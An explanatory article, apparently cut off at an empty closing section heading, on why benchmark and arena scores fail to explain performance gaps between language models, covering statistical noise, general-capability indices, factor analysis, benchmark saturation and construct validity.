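# Why benchmark scores do not explain performance gaps between language models, and what can

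## What a benchmark score records and what an explanation must add

A large language model is a computer program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use these models to answer questions, write software or hold a conversation. Developers, buyers and regulators compare them by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of the best known, MMLU, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. If one model scores 75% on a benchmark and another scores 78%, the score gap between them is three points.

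A score gap is easy to measure but much harder to explain. The model that scored 78% may be more able, but it may also have trained on similar questions, had more time to work, or been lucky. Any of these could produce the same two percentages.

### How answers become a score

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and metrics. A test dataset is a collection of inputs, typically paired with the desired outputs, that developers are supposed to keep out of the training data. A metric is a rule for scoring how well a model's output succeeded, and it usually produces a single number.

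These rules vary a good deal. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, covers about two dozen benchmarks. For some multiple-choice tests, a script finds the chosen letter in the reply and compares it with the key. For some open questions, another language model judges whether the reply matches the reference answer. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the model works at a command line, and the result passes or fails automated tests. AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 office workflows, gives credit for each completed objective but scores the whole task zero if the model violates any guardrail.

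The last step in computing a benchmark score is generally to average the results, which discards most of the record. Two models that score 50% may have solved the same half of the tasks or opposite halves, and one model's wrong answers may be much closer to correct than the other's. Explaining why one model did better requires looking at the individual answers, and often at what led to them.

### How votes become an arena rating

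Many requests have no answer key. Nobody can mark a wedding toast right or wrong, but most people can pick the better of two. Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, collects such preferences. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

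A statistical model then turns the votes into an arena rating for each language model. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every competitor a hidden strength and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two strengths. Fitting it means finding the strengths under which the recorded votes would have been most probable. Arena's code, which *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reprints, puts these strengths on the scale of Elo ratings in chess. A model that stands d points above its opponent should then win this share of their contests:

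1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 200-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 76%. Arena at first used Elo's procedure, which adjusts the ratings after every vote. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that these updates never converge to the models' true strengths, whereas a fit to all the votes at once does, provided that true strengths exist.

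On 22 November, Arena's (2026) text leaderboard covered 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. By the formula, a seven-point lead means that voters would prefer the leader about 51% of the time. Because neighbouring models are often this close, Arena also publishes a rank spread, which gives the best and worst place a model could hold given the uncertainty in all the ratings.

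Arena ratings only measure how models compare with one another. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1,260,967 Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, voters became harder to please, and the share of "both are bad" verdicts on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat, so the order of the models did not reflect the change in voters' standards.

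### How an index combines benchmarks

No single benchmark covers everything, so some organisations combine many of them into an index that gives each model one overall number. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category counts for a quarter. The company chooses the weights. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks but carries 10% of the index, so a ten-point gain there raises the total by one point.

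The research group Epoch AI builds its index differently. The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and borrows its method from school testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. This is the arena formula with a benchmark in place of the opposing model. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

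A benchmark's slope affects how far apart two models score. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. Models with capabilities of 140 and 150 should score 39% and 59% on WeirdML, a gap of 20 points, but 25% and 72% on ARC-AGI, a gap of 47 points.

### Ranking, predicting and explaining

People use benchmark scores to rank models, to predict how they will do on new tasks, and to explain why one model beat another. A score that works well for ranking or prediction may still not explain why one model did better.

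To rank models, a benchmark only has to put them in the right order. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks. Absolute accuracies generally do not carry over from one dataset to another, but image-recognition models kept their ImageNet order even on ImageNot, a deliberately noisy dataset that matches ImageNet only in size. Hardt is less confident about rankings of language models, because testers no longer know what text a model trained on, and because adding a weak model to a ranking that pools many tasks can reorder the top models.

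A benchmark score is useful for prediction only if it carries over to tasks outside the benchmark. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the approach behind Epoch AI's index and compared their capability estimates with a separate measure, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. They report an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A fit that good is useful even without an explanation of why any model is capable. Some of the prediction errors suggest causes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models fell short on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and less for images, which may well be right, though the fit cannot test it.

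An explanation must identify which difference between the models produced the gap and how the gap would change if someone removed that difference. Suppose the models at 75% and 78% differ in how much exam-like material they trained on. Hardt's remedy is to train both models further on the same task-specific data and test them again. If the gap vanishes, unequal preparation explains it. If the gap shrinks to one point, unequal preparation explains two of the three points and something else explains the third.

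A gap cannot always be divided among its causes. If it depends on two differences at once, removing either one will close it, so each seems to explain the whole gap. The extra training may also change more than how prepared a model is.

### Six rival causes

The higher-scoring model may have more of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. It may instead be better prepared, through training on material that resembles the tasks; a worse model, as Hardt puts it, "may have simply crammed better for the test". Or the questions themselves may have leaked into its training data.

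The test setup can also favour one model by giving it more working time, better tools or a better prompt. Artificial Analysis tries to hold conditions equal, but it allows reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, as many output tokens (pieces of text) as their developers permit, while other models get at most 16,384. Scores from outside sources are less uniform. Ho and colleagues warn that these scores generally do not use the same scaffold, the software that supplies a model with its instructions and tools. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), as of May 2026 Epoch AI's index took each model's best score on a benchmark across all the settings on file. A model with results from six settings therefore has more chances at a high score than a model with results from one.

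Style matters when a person or another model judges the answers, because a longer or better-formatted answer may win votes whatever its content. Arena adds style to the regression that produces its ratings to estimate how the models would compare if their styles were equal.

Chance can also produce a gap between two equally good models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. A different sample would have given a different score. The standard error measures how much scores typically vary from sample to sample. For right-or-wrong questions it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n the number of questions.

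On a 500-question benchmark, a score of 75% has a standard error of 1.94 points and a score of 78% has one of 1.85. If an analyst treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is √(1.94² + 1.85²), or about 2.7 points. A 95% confidence interval for the 3-point gap extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly −2.3 to +8.3 points.

This calculation discards information by ignoring that both models answered the same questions. Suppose both got 345 right and both got 80 wrong. On the other 75, the stronger model was right 45 times and the weaker one 30 times. The gap is still 15 questions, or three points, but calculating from the question-by-question differences gives a standard error of about 1.7 points and an interval from −0.4 to +6.4, which still includes zero. A fair coin tossed 75 times gives a split at least as lopsided as 45 to 30 in about one run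 out of ten.

So neither method rules out a true gap of zero, though three points remains the best single estimate. At the same rates of success and disagreement, the paired comparison would need about 640 questions for its interval to exclude zero, and the unpaired comparison would need more than 1,500.

Scores also vary by chance because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software, notes that two test runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons this randomness is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Testers can reduce it by asking each question many times and averaging the results. On HumanEval, a coding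 benchmark with 164 problems, Wang calculates that a gap between typical models must reach 11 points to count as significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 points in a paired one, and 2 to 4 points in a paired one with averaging.

Error bars, when published, are often too narrow. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Better statistics can show that chance alone does not explain a gap, but the other five causes remain possible.

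### What is inside a model

Ability, preparation, memorised questions and habits of style all come from training, so they must leave some trace inside the model. A language model splits text into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer takes the lists from the layer below, mixes in information from other tokens, and passes new lists to the layer above. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every text. The weights, a much larger set of numbers that determines what each layer computes, stay fixed once training ends. The model uses the activations at the top to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

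Training sets a model's weights. Developers first train a network on enormous amounts of general text to produce a base model, which can continue a passage but often makes a poor assistant. They then fine-tune it, training the same network further for a purpose such as chat. Because the fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, every internal difference between the two comes from the later training, which makes such pairs convenient for studying the cause of a performance gap. Two models from different companies have no such common starting point, and an activation in one has no obvious counterpart in the other.

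Researchers disagree about how much explanation is needed beyond a score. Some think a single overall capability number is nearly enough, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. Others, such as Hardt, would repair the tests. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) presents him as a critic who thinks benchmarks are broken but fixable. A third group would replace the single number with an ability profile, which estimates each ability separately, and break each gap down by the abilities the questions require. A fourth would look for differences inside the models, using tools such as crosscoders to find features, or learned concepts, that one model has and another lacks.

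## The case that one capability number is nearly enough

The simplest explanation of a score gap is that one model is more capable than the other, and that different benchmarks measure mostly the same capability. On this view, a model that beats another at mathematics will usually beat it at programming too, and one underlying difference explains most of both gaps. Special preparation, test conditions and chance also affect scores, but only slightly.

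The main evidence is that benchmarks that seem to have little in common rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares how 15 benchmarks rank the models they share. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks give the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A coding test therefore predicts how models rank in maths nearly as well as a second maths test does.

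### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is fitted

The Epoch Capabilities Index depends on this agreement, and it now covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI first puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1. On multiple-choice tests, it sets the score for random guessing to 0. If it knows some questions are faulty, it sets the highest attainable score to 1. This correction was large for the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, because the first three tiers had an error rate of 43%.

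A low score could mean a weak model or a hard benchmark. Testing the same models on several benchmarks helps tell which. If a model does well everywhere except on one benchmark, that benchmark is probably hard, and another model that does well on it is probably very capable. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities and difficulties together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, by minimizing the squared errors. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others.

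The formula from the previous section, 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), can then predict a score that nobody has measured. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Suppose a model scores 75% on WeirdML, and that this is all anyone knows about it. Its capability must satisfy

0.08 × (C − 145.4) = ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.10

so C is about 159.1. Its expected score on ARC-AGI is then

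1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 13.7)) ≈ 95%

A rival model that scores 78% on WeirdML would have a capability of 161.2 and an expected ARC-AGI score of 97%. On this account, a difference of about two points in capability produces both the three-point gap on one benchmark and the two-point gap on the other.

A model with a single capability value can score very differently on different benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at its medium reasoning setting has an index value of about 142. It scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a school maths competition, and 19% on FrontierMath.

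### How well a few numbers predict the rest

Ho and colleagues compared the scores implied by their fit with the actual scores. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. But they had used those same scores to make the fit, so this was not a test on new data.

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the other half and from the other models' scores. Their method, BenchPress, describes each model by its average level and two further numbers. Its median error was 4.6 percentage points. With scores from five well-chosen benchmarks, it predicted the rest of a model's scores with a median error of 3.93 points. They also tested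 it on 27 newly released models, using five scores from each model and a table of scores that ended before that model's release. The median error was 4.83 points.

These errors look small next to the noise in the scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the testing software can shift a model's benchmark score by more than five points, which no measure of capability could predict. Individual questions also overlap a great deal. In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) cut six benchmarks to 3% of their questions without changing the overall conclusions.

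An error of 4.6 points is still larger than the three-point gap between models at 75% and 78%. BenchPress got 92.1% of pairwise rankings right, but only with a five-point tolerance on the true scores. A few numbers can therefore place a model roughly, but they can't determine which of two closely matched models will score higher.

### What principal component analysis finds

The index assumes a single capability, but principal component analysis (PCA) does not. PCA takes a table of models' benchmark scores and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, called the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variance while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If all benchmarks rose and fell together, the first component would account for all the variance.

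In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI applied PCA to the data behind the index, which then combined 39 benchmarks. The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, with the twelve largest ranging from 0.19 to 0.30, so it amounts to a measure of general performance. Burnham also ran a parallel analysis, which compares the components with those from random data of the same shape. The first component was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

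The second component gave positive weights to agentic benchmarks, in which a model uses software over many steps, and negative weights to two vision benchmarks and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on this component, which Burnham called "Claudiness", were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

This result depends on how Burnham prepared the data. He kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and took the best score where a model had several reasoning settings. Many scores were still missing, so he filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models, giving the closest ones more weight. A Claude model's nearest neighbours are probably other Claude models, so the filled-in scores may make the family look more uniform than it is. Missing scores also distorted the first attempt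 in *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks*, which used Epoch AI's data too. That attempt grouped benchmarks by release date instead of content, because the date determined which models had taken them.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos avoided filled-in scores by analysing blocks of the table with nothing missing. The first component explained between 78% and 90% of the variance, and the first two together always explained more than 90%. But these blocks are small, ranging from 42 models on four benchmarks to six models on 13. In the full table, with missing scores filled in by their method, the second component separated coding and long documents from competition maths and agentic web search. Several older Claude models were again near the coding end.

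Claude's profile has since changed. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for maths and software, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. Each keeps the benchmark difficulties from the general index but estimates a model's capability only from benchmarks in its subject. A model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at maths as a typical model with a general index of 160, but less well elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude scored higher on the software index than on the general index, and lower on the maths index. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, however, the maths index was within one point of the general index.

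### How far other analyses agree

Most other researchers looking for common factors in model scores have also found a dominant one. Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), though it fitted the data poorly until they added a smaller one for knowledge, reading and writing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) needed only one factor, as did *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), which covered only cybersecurity tasks. Krakauer tracked the general factor over time in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The exception is Burnell and colleagues, who found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). Even those factors overlapped. *Quantifying construct validity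 in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor with 66% of the variance, plus a smaller factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
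| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component with 90% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | First component with 95% |

These percentages are not directly comparable. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is

r + (1 − r)/K

So the share mostly restates the average correlation, though it is higher when there are fewer benchmarks. It also depends on which models are included. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project that rates the abilities each task demands, attributes the conflicting results to changing populations of models and to benchmark sets that cover too little.

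Release dates are the most obvious way the mix of models can mislead, because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Krakauer tested how much this matters by subtracting from each score the value predicted by a linear trend over time. The first component's share fell only from 90% to 77%. Models that are strong for their date in one subject therefore tend to be strong for their date in others, which is good evidence for the one-number view.

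Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, its share of the variance was 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four released after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. He acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a decline. He also reports that after he removed the general factor from five benchmarks, the leftover scores were mostly negatively correlated, averaging −0.24, which he reads as a sign of hidden specialisation. But the negative average is no evidence of specialisation, because subtracting an almost evenly weighted sum of five scores forces the leftovers to correlate at about −0.25 on average, whatever the models are like. The two pairs that stayed positively correlated, MATH with GPQA Diamond and GSM8K with HumanEval, are more informative.

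### One ability, or many that developers raise together

Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant component. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, and raising it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each has to be improved separately. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities at once.

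The deep and contingent worlds can produce the same scores. Suppose three successive models score 40%, 60% and 80% on coding, and 30%, 50% and 70% on maths. In the deep world, one ability rose twice and raised both scores each time. In the contingent world, a coding team and a maths team each added 20 points twice. The two scores correlate perfectly either way. The results would differ only if the company disbanded the maths team after the second model. The third model's maths score would then still reach 70% in the deep world but stay at 50% in the contingent one.

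Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. He sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries, though that training might also improve other skills. Claude's maths gap later narrowed, which fits both worlds, since Anthropic may have worked on maths directly or the models may have improved at it through general progress. However, rankings on different benchmarks agree more closely once every model has trained on the same task data, so unequal preparation may be hiding some of what models have in common.

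Burnham proposes testing this by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure it has not leaked into training data, and checking whether its scores follow the general component. They should in the deep world, but much less in the contingent world, because no developer has paid for that ability. Outsiders cannot see a model's training data, so it is hard for them to know what counts as unusual for that model. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

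Epoch AI has since built benchmarks that come close to what he describes. Its *Mystery Game Puzzles* consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and it keeps the game's identity secret so that developers cannot prepare for it. Epoch AI also tests models on the board game Earthborne Rangers and plots each score against the one the index would predict. Both benchmarks are now part of the index, so a clean test would have to fit the index without them. Even a strong correlation would be inconclusive, because an unfamiliar game may require skills that developers already train, such as planning several moves ahead.

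### A summary of correlations and its uses

People had the same argument about human intelligence long before language models existed. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he attributed this to a general factor, *g*. The statistician Cosma Shalizi objects in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that a general factor appears whenever all the correlations are positive, whatever produced them. He generated a thousand random sets of positive correlations among five imaginary tests. On average, a single factor described 47% of the variance, though the simulation included no general ability.

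Shalizi also revives a model that Godfrey Thomson published in the 1910s, in which each test draws on a large sample of small, independent abilities. Suppose there are 100 of these, all equally important, and each benchmark uses 80 of them at random. Any two benchmarks will share about 64, so their scores will correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8. By the formula above, the first component of ten such benchmarks would hold 82% of the variance. Parallel analysis would not reveal that there are 100 abilities rather than one, because it only tests whether the correlations could have arisen by chance.

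The correlations between benchmark scores might come from one ability, from overlapping abilities, from developers who improve everything together, or from benchmarks that are more alike than their names suggest. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* attributes its own 75% factor to the last of these. Epoch AI therefore goes too far when it writes that the correlations point to "a common factor driving AI capabilities". Saying that one model beat another because its capability is two points higher also explains little. The capability estimates were calculated from the scores, so this mostly restates them, and it does not identify anything a developer could change to close the gap.

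Defenders of the single number can reply that most people who consult it do not need a causal explanation. Shalizi's own example of a harmless factor analysis supports them. He reduced ten measurements of cars to two factors that described 83% of the variance, and the first was roughly size. That factor would help a buyer narrow down the choice, even though nobody thinks it causes a car to have a large engine and many seats. Similarly, a company that needs a model for a broad mix of work can reasonably start with the highest-ranked ones it can afford, whether the deep or the contingent account is true.

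A single capability number works best when the candidate models are far apart and the work is varied. Epoch AI warns that its index may give a low value to a highly specialised model that is very good in its field, and that developers who optimise for benchmarks can make their models look more capable than they are. The number is least useful for choosing between close rivals. In November 2026, two models that roughly tied on the index finished 17 points apart on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

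## Saturated tests and narrow coverage

Two models may tie on an index because they are equally good, because the tests behind it are too easy to distinguish them, or because those tests leave out tasks on which the models differ. The two faults in the tests are comparatively easy to check, since anyone can study the published questions and scores, whereas outsiders can rarely see how a developer trained its model.

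### Measuring saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a saturated benchmark as one that can no longer reliably distinguish the top models, though people often use the term when the best models approach 100% or match human experts. Under the paper's definition, the top scores must be both statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If five models all score around 30%, their scores may be indistinguishable but are probably not near that limit. Akhtar and colleagues call such a benchmark stagnated, because a better kind of model could spread the scores out again.

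To measure saturation, they subtract the fifth-best score from the best and divide by the standard error of that gap, which gives a ratio R. Their saturation index is

exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models tie and falls to 0.02 when they are two standard errors apart. A benchmark counts as saturated at 0.7 or above, when the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. The formula measures only the first condition. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which progress has stalled can also get a high value.

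Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 documents in which major developers reported their models' results. They kept those that appeared in at least five documents and had clear scoring rules and up-to-date leaderboards. They then added some widely cited benchmarks and others to fill gaps, which brought the total to 60, all text-only. A team of 23 researchers then recorded the features of each one, and the study relates saturation to 14 properties, such as age, size, answer format and who wrote the questions.

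Nearly half of the benchmarks, 29 of 60, were saturated, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. The saturation rate was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old. That trend is not statistically significant on its own, but when Akhtar and colleagues fitted all the main properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. A benchmark's citation count made no clear difference once they accounted for its age.

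The figure of nearly half depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the noise. They replace n, the number of questions, with its square root in the usual formula for the standard error, so that a few very large benchmarks do not look unsaturated just because of their size. A 500-question benchmark then counts as if it had 22 questions. If its top and fifth-ranked models score 78% and 75%, the standard error of the gap rises from 2.7 points to 12.7, and the saturation index rises from 0.29 to 0.95.

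They checked how much this choice matters by replacing the square root of n with n itself. The benchmarks kept almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% stayed in the same band on a five-band scale from "very low" to "very high". The study is therefore much better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated. The finding that larger tests are less saturated also results partly from the formula, which includes the number of questions.

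### Which safeguards delay it

Benchmark designers often keep their questions secret so that a test will stay useful longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. The advice is sensible, since developers can practise on similar tasks without seeing the real ones. But the sample had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. If secrecy cut the saturation rate from 50% to 25%, the expected number of saturated private benchmarks would fall from two to one, and no analysis could detect that difference.

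Having experts write the questions looks more promising. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age, and some, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the top models after years of use. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated, but they were also older on average. It is unclear from the study whether experts write better questions or only harder ones.

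Several other popular remedies made little difference to saturation. Multiple-choice benchmarks were no more saturated than those with open answers. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, which probably explains most of the difference.

Even tests that were once very difficult now leave little or no room for higher scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. A later model can beat it by at most two points on any of these tests, however much better it is.

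Saturation doesn't necessarily mean the test is flawed. If a benchmark is valid and the best models all score near the top, they have probably mastered the task, and a buyer who needs only that task can choose the cheapest of them. But the benchmark no longer helps explain why one of those models does better elsewhere.

### How wrong answer keys and a ceiling scramble the top ranks

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and the answer key is wrong on ten of them. A model that answered everything correctly would score 95%. Of five models tested, the best answers 99% of the other 190 questions correctly on average, and the remaining four answer 98%, so the best model makes half as many mistakes on those questions as each of the others.

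The best model's expected lead is only 1.9 questions, or about one percentage point, so luck on individual questions can easily outweigh it. If every answer is an independent draw, the best model finishes alone in first only about 41% of the time. In the other 59% it ties or loses, and the leaderboard doesn't show that its error rate is half that of the others.

The ten faulty questions make this worse, because a model can score on them only by making the same mistake as whoever wrote the key, perhaps because both relied on the same misleading web page. If a weaker model does this on two questions, it erases the best model's entire expected lead.

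Faulty keys do much less harm when models are far apart than when their true scores differ by only a handful of questions. When Epoch AI corrected the faulty problems in FrontierMath in 2026, scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of online posts. Most models lose the same point on a question with a faulty key, so their scores fall but their order changes little.

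Faulty scoring can also make a test look harder than it is. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models kept failing had automated tests that rejected working solutions. A plateau in those scores could be mistaken for a limit on what models can do, even though faulty scoring caused part of it.

### Construct validity

A benchmark can have an error-free answer key and leave models room to improve, yet still measure the wrong ability or only part of the intended one. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers needed it for traits, such as personality, that they could not observe directly.

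Two kinds of validity matter especially for comparing models. Content validity requires a test's tasks to cover every important aspect of the ability being tested. A programming test made up only of short puzzles lacks it, because most programming involves large bodies of existing code. Discriminant validity requires a test's scores to differ from scores on tests of other abilities. Many benchmarks seem weak on this, since benchmarks from different categories rank models nearly as similarly as benchmarks from the same category do.

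In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how carefully researchers address validity when they build benchmarks. Of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in their titles or abstracts. The team used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to narrow these to 522, and human reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

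The 29 reviewers worked on papers in their own areas of expertise. For each paper, one reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims its designers made. A second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories, and the first checked the result. These were some of the main counts:

| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
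|---|---|
| Scores at least partly by exact match with a reference answer | 81.3% |
| Defines the ability it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Treats that ability as a combination of several | 61.2% |
| Offers evidence that it is valid | 53.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

When designers defined what a benchmark was measuring, the definition was contested 47.8% of the time. Researchers disagree, for example, about what "harmlessness" means. Designers also often chose tasks for convenience, taking all of them from readily available datasets in 12.3% of cases and some of them in another 27.0%.

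Bean and colleagues give AIME, an American school mathematics competition, as an example of narrow coverage. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers, which language models find difficult. Two models that differ mainly in arithmetic could get the same score.

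The most important finding for explaining score gaps may be that 61.2% of benchmarks combine several abilities. GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, requires a model to understand a story, reason about it and do the sums. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school maths but want more caution about treating it as a test of logical reasoning. A model that misreads the stories and one that gets the sums wrong can get the same score, although their developers would need to fix different things.

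Small differences between these percentages mean little, because the reviewers' agreement on the 46 papers they examined twice averaged 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies published outside conferences. The review records what designers did and reported, which is only indirect evidence of whether their tests work, since a designer may have chosen good tasks without writing down why.

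### Equal totals and opposite strengths

Narrow coverage and arbitrary weights can make a tie out of two very different models. Suppose a benchmark has 50 coding questions and 50 maths questions. Model A gets 90% of the coding questions and 60% of the maths questions right, and model B does the reverse. Both score 75%. But anyone who changes the mix of topics will find a winner:

| | Coding | Maths | Half coding | 60% coding | 40% coding |
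|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 75% | 78% | 72% |
| Model B | 60% | 90% | 75% | 72% | 78% |

If w is the share of coding questions, model A leads by 30 × (2w − 1) points. It leads by three points when 55% of the questions are about coding and trails by three when 45% are. A three-point gap could therefore come entirely from the benchmark designer's mix of topics, even if the models have the same average ability across the two subjects.

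Increasing the benchmark to 5,000 questions in each subject would not help here, because it would only confirm the tie more precisely. Narrow coverage is therefore harder to notice than saturation, since the error bars can be tiny even when the scores would mislead someone who needs a programmer.

Leading models show this pattern, though less strongly. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. It set a record of 170 on the maths index but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software index. The general index would mislead a company choosing a model to write software, although the two models are only a few points apart on both the general and software indexes.

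### Epoch AI's test on its own work

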